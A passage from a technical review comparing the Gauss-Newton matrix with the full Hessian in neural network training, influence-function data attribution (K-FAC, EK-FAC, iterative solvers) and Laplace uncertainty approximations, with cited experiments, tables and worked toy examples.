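Accuracy with Gauss-Newton rose to about 90% within ten steps and then fell. Best McKay and colleagues attribute this to the output Hessian, whose eigenvalues approach zero on images that the network classifies confidently, which makes dividing by them numerically unstable. Newton's method also contains the output Hessian, and they suggest that $R$ may have compensated for its small eigenvalues. The cosine between the Newton and Gauss-Newton steps fell from 0.30 to 0.22 as the accuracy of the network from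 which they took the weights rose from about 75% to 85%. In the regression test, the two steps instead became more similar as the network improved.

This result is compatible with the success of $G$ in the language models of Abreu and colleagues. The next word of a text often remains uncertain, so the output Hessian does not vanish as it does on easily recognised digits. Running Muon for a limited number of steps also acts as damping, because it doesn't fully solve for the step along directions of very low curvature. But an undamped $G$ is a poor choice for a classifier that can become almost certain about its training data.

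### Two explanations for the same gain

One explanation for the success of $G$ is that it leaves out $R$, whose curvature is misleading. $R$ can give $H$ negative eigenvalues, which reverse the Newton step along their eigenvectors, and small batches estimate $R$ poorly. The weaker damping that Martens and Sutskever report fits this explanation.

The alternative is that dropping $R$ changes the geometry of the step. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) had already interpreted Hessian-free training with $G$ this way, as natural gradient descent. In the two-weight network, replacing the product $ab$ with a single weight $c$ makes the output linear in the weight, so $R$ disappears. At $c = 1$ both methods then raise the output by 3. With two weights, Gauss-Newton still raises it by 3 to first order, but Newton's method does not. Newton's step therefore depends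 on how one parameterizes the function, while the Gauss-Newton step depends on it only through damping.

Best McKay and colleagues also give a weaker argument for the geometric view. They reason that if a step is short enough for a quadratic model of the loss to hold, the network is effectively linear over that step, so the curvature in $R$ may do harm. But the contributions of $G$ and $R$ to the change in the loss both shrink with the square of the step length, so $R$ does not become negligible relative to $G$ for short steps. Cai and colleagues found that the quadratic model with the full Hessian predicted the loss better over small steps than the one with $G$, so if $R$ makes the steps worse, it is not because it makes the local model less accurate.

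An experiment could separate the explanations by comparing four matrices from the same weights: $G$, $H$ with its negative eigenvalues clipped, $|H|$, and $J^\top J$. The network would have to be small enough to compute every step exactly, and the damping and step length would have to be tuned separately for each matrix. If $R$ does harm only through its negative eigenvalues and its noise, $|H|$ computed on all the training data should do at least as well as $G$, and so should $H$ wherever it has no negative eigenvalues. If the geometry matters, $G$ should still do better in those cases. Rewriting the network with different weights that compute the same function should then change how well $H$ and $|H|$ perform, but barely change how well $G$ performs.

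Each study above made only part of this comparison. Dauphin and colleagues tested $|H|$ against a damped $H$ but took their figure for $G$ from earlier work. Best McKay and colleagues tested $G$ and $J^\top J$ against a clipped $H$. The regression results favour the geometric explanation, since the outputs moved as the theory predicts for $G$. The digit results support only part of it, because the best method kept the Jacobian but dropped the curvature of both the loss and the network.

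## Influence functions and uncertainty estimates

Influence functions and Laplace approximations apply the inverse of the curvature matrix once, at the trained weights, so any error from dropping the residual term $R$ stays in the result. Training can recover from a poor curvature matrix, because a line search can shorten a bad step and the next step uses a new gradient.

### The influence formula

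To derive the influence function, suppose one adds $\epsilon$ times the loss $\ell_m$ of a training example to the training loss $L$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero again, so $\nabla L(w) + \epsilon \nabla \ell_m(w) = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, starting from the old minimum, gives

$$\frac{dw}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_m,$$

where $g_m$ is the example's gradient. Removing one of $N$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so it moves the weights by about $H^{-1}g_m/N$. If $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on a query, such as a test image, removal changes the query's loss by about $1/N$ times

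$$g_q^\top H^{-1} g_m.$$

This is the influence score. A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on the query, so the example helped.

The derivation needs a true minimum and a positive definite Hessian $H$. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that networks rarely meet either condition, since training usually stops early and the loss is not convex. Practitioners therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ plus a damping constant $\lambda$, which is positive definite for any positive $\lambda$.

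The two-weight network $z = ab$ shows what can go wrong with $H$. Suppose training on a single example with target 4 stopped at $(1, 1)$. According to the formula with $H$, upweighting the example by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $\epsilon$ times the Newton step from that point, which takes the output away from the target. Using $G$ replaces the Newton step with the Gauss-Newton step, which takes the output towards the target.

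### What a score with G estimates

A natural test of a score is to delete an example, retrain the network and compare. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that $G$-based scores often fail this test, and they divided the discrepancy into five parts:

1. Retraining from random weights can reach a different minimum from continuing at the trained weights.
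2. Damping acts as a penalty on distance from the trained weights, which retraining does not have.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula linearises the response to $\epsilon$.
5. Software solves for the inverse only approximately.

The first three parts dominated in the experiments. Only the last two are calculation errors, because the others come from asking a different question.

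Bae and colleagues identified what the score does estimate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights that minimises the drift of the network's predictions from its current ones, minus $\epsilon$ times the loss on the example to be removed, plus the damping penalty. For squared error and cross-entropy, the drift is equivalent to the training loss with every label replaced by the network's current prediction.

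The Hessian of this drift at the trained weights is exactly $G$, as with the drift loss described earlier. The trained weights also minimise the drift, whether or not training had converged. The score with $G + \lambda I$ is therefore the exact first-order answer to this question. *Steering by Influence* (2026) repeats this point to justify its own scores.

Bae and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change each procedure produced.

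| Network | Retraining from initial weights | Retraining from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, the correlations with retraining are very noisy. The last column tests only the linearisation and the solver, because $G$ is by construction the curvature of the proximal Bregman objective. None of the columns compares $G$ with $H$, but they affect how to interpret such a comparison. Adding $R$ back would make the score worse if the aim is to estimate the proximal Bregman response, and can help only if the aim is to predict retraining.

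### Layer blocks, K-FAC and EK-FAC

$G$ is itself too large to invert for most networks, so influence calculations usually approximate it further. Each step discards something different.

A layerwise approximation lets one invert each layer's block of $G$ separately, but the block for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs still has a million rows.

K-FAC replaces each block with two small matrices. Let $a$ be the vector of inputs to the layer, and $s$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output sums, for a label drawn from the model's predictions. The gradient for the layer's weights contains every product of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $s$, which is the Kronecker product $a \otimes s$. The block of $G$ is the average of this gradient's outer product, and K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

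$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[ss^\top\big].$$

Inverting the right-hand side only requires the inverses of two matrices with 1,000 rows each. The approximation is exact if $aa^\top$ and $ss^\top$ are uncorrelated across examples. Suppose instead that a layer has a single weight, and half the examples have $a = 1$ and $s = 0$ while the other half have $a = 0$ and $s = 1$. The weight's gradient is always zero, so its curvature in $G$ is zero, but K-FAC gives ½ × ½ = ¼.

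EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and replaces its eigenvalues with the measured average of the squared gradient along each eigenvector. In the one-weight example this gives the correct value of zero. In a real layer the eigenvectors may still be wrong. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to approximate damped $G$ for language models with up to about 50 billion parameters.

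### Which approximation costs the most

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of each step separately. They trained small tanh networks on 1,797 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits so that they could compute $H$ and invert it directly. To measure the actual effect of removing data, they retrained on 100 random halves of the training set with 50 random seeds each, or 5,000 networks per setting. The attribution score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on test images.

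They also measured the error of each approximate inverse. They multiplied a training gradient by the inverse and then by $H$, and checked how far the result was from the original gradient. $H$ generally had the lowest error or was level with $G$, followed by the layerwise version of $G$, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total change between $H$ and K-FAC, for networks of depth 8 with 16 units per layer.

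| Step | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of lost score, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ to $G$ | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| $G$ to layer blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Kronecker factorisation, which covers the last two steps, caused about 90% of the error at both stages. Early in training, however, dropping $R$ accounted for most of the loss in attribution score while adding little to the error. Hong and colleagues describe the 71.6 as a drop in percentage points, but each column adds up to 100%, so it must be a share of the total loss in attribution score, not a 72% fall in the score itself. In their table for different widths, the changes have the opposite sign and add up to +100%, but these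 are probably also shares of a loss, since the text reports the same ordering of methods there.

By 1,000 epochs the network fits its training data closely and $R$ has shrunk, so dropping it has little effect. The effect also varied with depth. At 100 epochs, replacing $H$ with $G$ accounted for 12% of the lost score in networks of depth 1, 40% at depth 4 and 19% at depth 8.

The advantage of $H$ at 10 epochs is surprising, because Hong and colleagues inverted its negative eigenvalues along with the positive ones. In a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the formula predicts a change of the wrong sign for a network trained for a limited time. Suppose the curvature along some direction is −0.5, the gradient starts at zero, and one adds $\epsilon$ times a new loss with slope $g$. After ten steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights have moved by about $-1.26\,\epsilon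 g$, but the formula with $H$ predicts $+2\,\epsilon g$. The benefit of $H$ must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from directions in which $R$ adds positive curvature that $G$ lacks.

Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded eigenvalues smaller than $10^{-4}$ in absolute value. They did not test other cut-offs, so part of the gap between $H$ and $G$ could depend on this one. The networks had only a few thousand weights, and the study included no convolutional networks or transformers. The networks also used tanh, which matters because dropping $R$ does not change the layer blocks in a ReLU network.

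### Better solutions with G

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, improved attribution without using $H$. They start from the EK-FAC estimate and refine it by repeatedly multiplying by the damped $G$ itself, using EK-FAC to scale each correction. Most runs converged in fewer than 200 iterations. The refinement removes the errors of the layerwise and Kronecker approximations, but not the error from dropping $R$.

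They tested networks on regression data, images and text, with the same kind of retraining score as Hong and colleagues. The refined answer scored higher than EK-FAC in almost all settings. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over several trained networks, the correlation was 0.25 using EK-FAC and 0.6 using the refined answer. The gain may have been so large there because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers.

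LiSSA, the older method of solving for the inverse, also multiplies repeatedly by $G$ but without the EK-FAC scaling. Stopping it after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 40, the step size is 0.02 and the damping is 0.001. After 1,000 iterations, the solution has converged along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 but is only a fifth complete along one with eigenvalue 0.01.

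Wang and colleagues showed that these flat directions matter. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attribution score fell when they kept only the part of the solution along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Attribution is therefore more sensitive to $R$ than the choice of a learning rate is. $H$ and $G$ agree on their largest eigenvalues, but they diverged further down the spectrum in the transformer that Meterez and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues used $G$ throughout, so their experiments do not show whether the tail of $H$ would give better scores.

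Influence estimates also have errors that better curvature does not fix. The influence score for a group of examples is usually the sum of the individual scores, which counts near-duplicates twice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for each pair of examples and matches retraining much better on six combinations of data set and model. It still uses damped $G$ and approximates the inverse with EK-FAC.

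### Large models

Solving the linear system with $H$ itself has failed at scale. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, tried it on models that answer questions about images. The models had about 2 billion parameters, of which roughly 600 million were in the influence calculation. The team used conjugate gradients, which repeatedly stopped early because of negative curvature. The largest influence score was 0.19 with a limit of 10 iterations, 0.35 with 40 and 3.31 with 160. The ten most influential examples with a limit of 10 and the ten with a limit of 160 had none in common.

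Switching to $G$ removed the negative curvature, but the solver still did not converge reliably, even with substantial damping. The empirical Fisher, computed from 32 examples, was stable because the 32 gradients were nearly orthogonal and covered very little of the weight space. Applying its damped inverse therefore hardly changed the query gradient (the cosine between the gradient before and after was 0.987), and the resulting scores were close to plain gradient similarity.

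Yao and colleagues therefore used EK-FAC. In tests small enough for them to construct the target matrix, the cosine similarity between EK-FAC's result and the exact one was at least 0.997. They did not compare the scores from $H$ or $G$ with retraining, so their experiment shows that the calculation with $H$ was unstable but does not establish whether $H$ is the wrong matrix. Hong and colleagues avoided the instability by computing all the eigenvalues of a much smaller $H$.

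In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model learned a given skill from the examples with high influence scores. They trained GPT-2-sized models with and without the sentences containing a grammatical construction or a fact, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the construction or fact itself. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly improve the results, so they left the correction out. On the digit networks, by contrast, EK-FAC generally beat K-FAC, but Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and evaluated it differently.

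### Laplace approximations

The Laplace approximation is the method from the first section that describes the plausible weights by a Gaussian centred on the trained ones. The inverse of the Gaussian's covariance, called the precision matrix, is the curvature of the negative log-probability of the weights:

$$P = N H + \delta I.$$

$H$ appears with a factor of $N$ because the log-probability is a sum over examples, not an average. The constant $\delta$ comes from the prior, which describes how large one expects the weights to be before seeing the data. This constant corresponds to weight decay of strength $\delta/N$ during training.

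$P$ must be positive definite, because a negative eigenvalue would mean a negative variance. The prior may be too weak to ensure this. The VGG-16 network in an earlier section had a Hessian eigenvalue of −0.004 or below after fitting all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Multiplying by $N$ gives −200 or below, so $\delta$ would have to exceed 200. That corresponds to a weight decay of 0.004, eight times the value that Bae and colleagues used for their convolutional networks. With $G$ in place of $H$, any positive $\delta$ is enough.

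The choice of loss affects how much the data narrow the Laplace approximation to the posterior. For a network with one output, the output Hessians of 50,000 examples add up to 50,000 under squared error. Under binary cross-entropy, they add up to only about 2.3 if every example has a logit of 10. The Laplace approximation for a confident classifier can therefore be almost as wide as the prior in many directions.

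### Predicting with the linearised network

One can make a prediction by drawing many weight vectors from the Gaussian, running the network with each and averaging the outputs. When the Gaussian is based on $G$, these predictions are often much worse than those of the trained network alone. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, attribute this to a mismatch between the Gaussian and the network used for prediction. $G$ is the exact Hessian of the linearised network's loss, so the Gaussian describes which weights are plausible for that network. The paper therefore argues for making the predictions with the linearised network too.

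*Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) proves the stronger result that the Laplace approximation with $G$ is the exact posterior distribution of the weights in a Bayesian linear regression. For squared error, this is regression with the linearised network. For cross-entropy, it also involves replacing the loss with its second-order expansion, which Roulet and Blondel distinguish from linearising the network.

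The two-weight network shows both the mismatch and the effect of $R$. Suppose there are many examples, all with a target of 4 and a noise variance of 1, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The trained weights are both about 2. Along $(1, -1)$, $G$ is zero, so the precision is only 0.1 and the variance is 10. If we draw weights from this distribution and multiply them, the average output is about −1, because moving a distance $s$ along $(1, -1)$ lowers the product by $s^2/2$. The linearised network's average output stays at 4.

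$H$ gives a variance of 5 in the same direction. The prior pulls the weights towards zero, so the output stays below the target by $0.1/N$. Summed over $N$ examples, this error gives $R$ a curvature of 0.1 along $(1, -1)$, the same as the prior's. Dropping $R$ therefore doubles the variance at any sample size. Even with $H$, the average output of the original network is only 1.5, so most of the underfitting comes from using a Gaussian with a strongly curved network. In the linearised network, the variance along $(1, -1)$ has no effect on the output.

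Immer and colleagues compared the two prediction methods on image classifiers, using a K-FAC version of $G$. The last column gives the chance that a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, receives a more uncertain prediction than a CIFAR-10 image.

| Prediction | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | Detecting unfamiliar images |
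|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 91.4% | 80.9% | 0.066 | 0.79 |
| Sampled weights, original network | 84.4% | 21.7% | 0.095 | 0.69 |
| Sampled weights, linearised network | 92.3% | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.84 |

Linearising the predictions restored the accuracy and improved the detection of unfamiliar images compared with the trained weights alone. Calibration on CIFAR-10 was still worse than with no uncertainty estimate. On a small digit data set, the linearised predictions had a test loss of 0.25, against 0.88 for the original network with sampled weights and 0.09 for the trained weights alone.

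One can also keep the original network and shrink the Gaussian with extra damping, but the damping constant then determines much of the reported uncertainty. In the same comparison, this method reached 80.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but was worse than linearising at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Laplace approximations with the full Hessian

David MacKay introduced the Laplace approximation for neural networks in 1992 and used the full Hessian on small networks. Recent work seldom does, and $G$ has become the reference even where networks are small enough for exact matrices. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026), for example, computes the full covariance for a network of 11,878 weights to judge approximations that need less compute, but it treats the inverse of damped $G$ as the exact covariance.

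*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, building the covariance for image-generating models from $H$ with a low-rank Lanczos approximation. Each draw from the Gaussian gives a starting direction, and the weights then follow a curved path that bends away from regions of high loss. This is another way to account for the curvature that a Gaussian misses, and it leaves the network unchanged. The resulting models copied their training data less and still produced good samples. The method was not run with $G$, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare $H$ with $G$ in a Laplace approximation.

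Such a comparison would also have to separate the effect of omitting $R$ from the effects of the other approximations, which vary between data sets. In *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026), which applies the method to a different kind of model, keeping the curvature of only the last group of weights worked best on two regression data sets but poorly on a third, where keeping a block for every group worked best. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), an earlier systematic comparison found that the versions for neural networks that need the least computation, which use only the diagonal or only the last layer, often predict as well as more faithful ones. If the outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, that layer's block of $R$ is zero, so a last-layer Laplace approximation with $G$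 already uses the exact Hessian for those weights.
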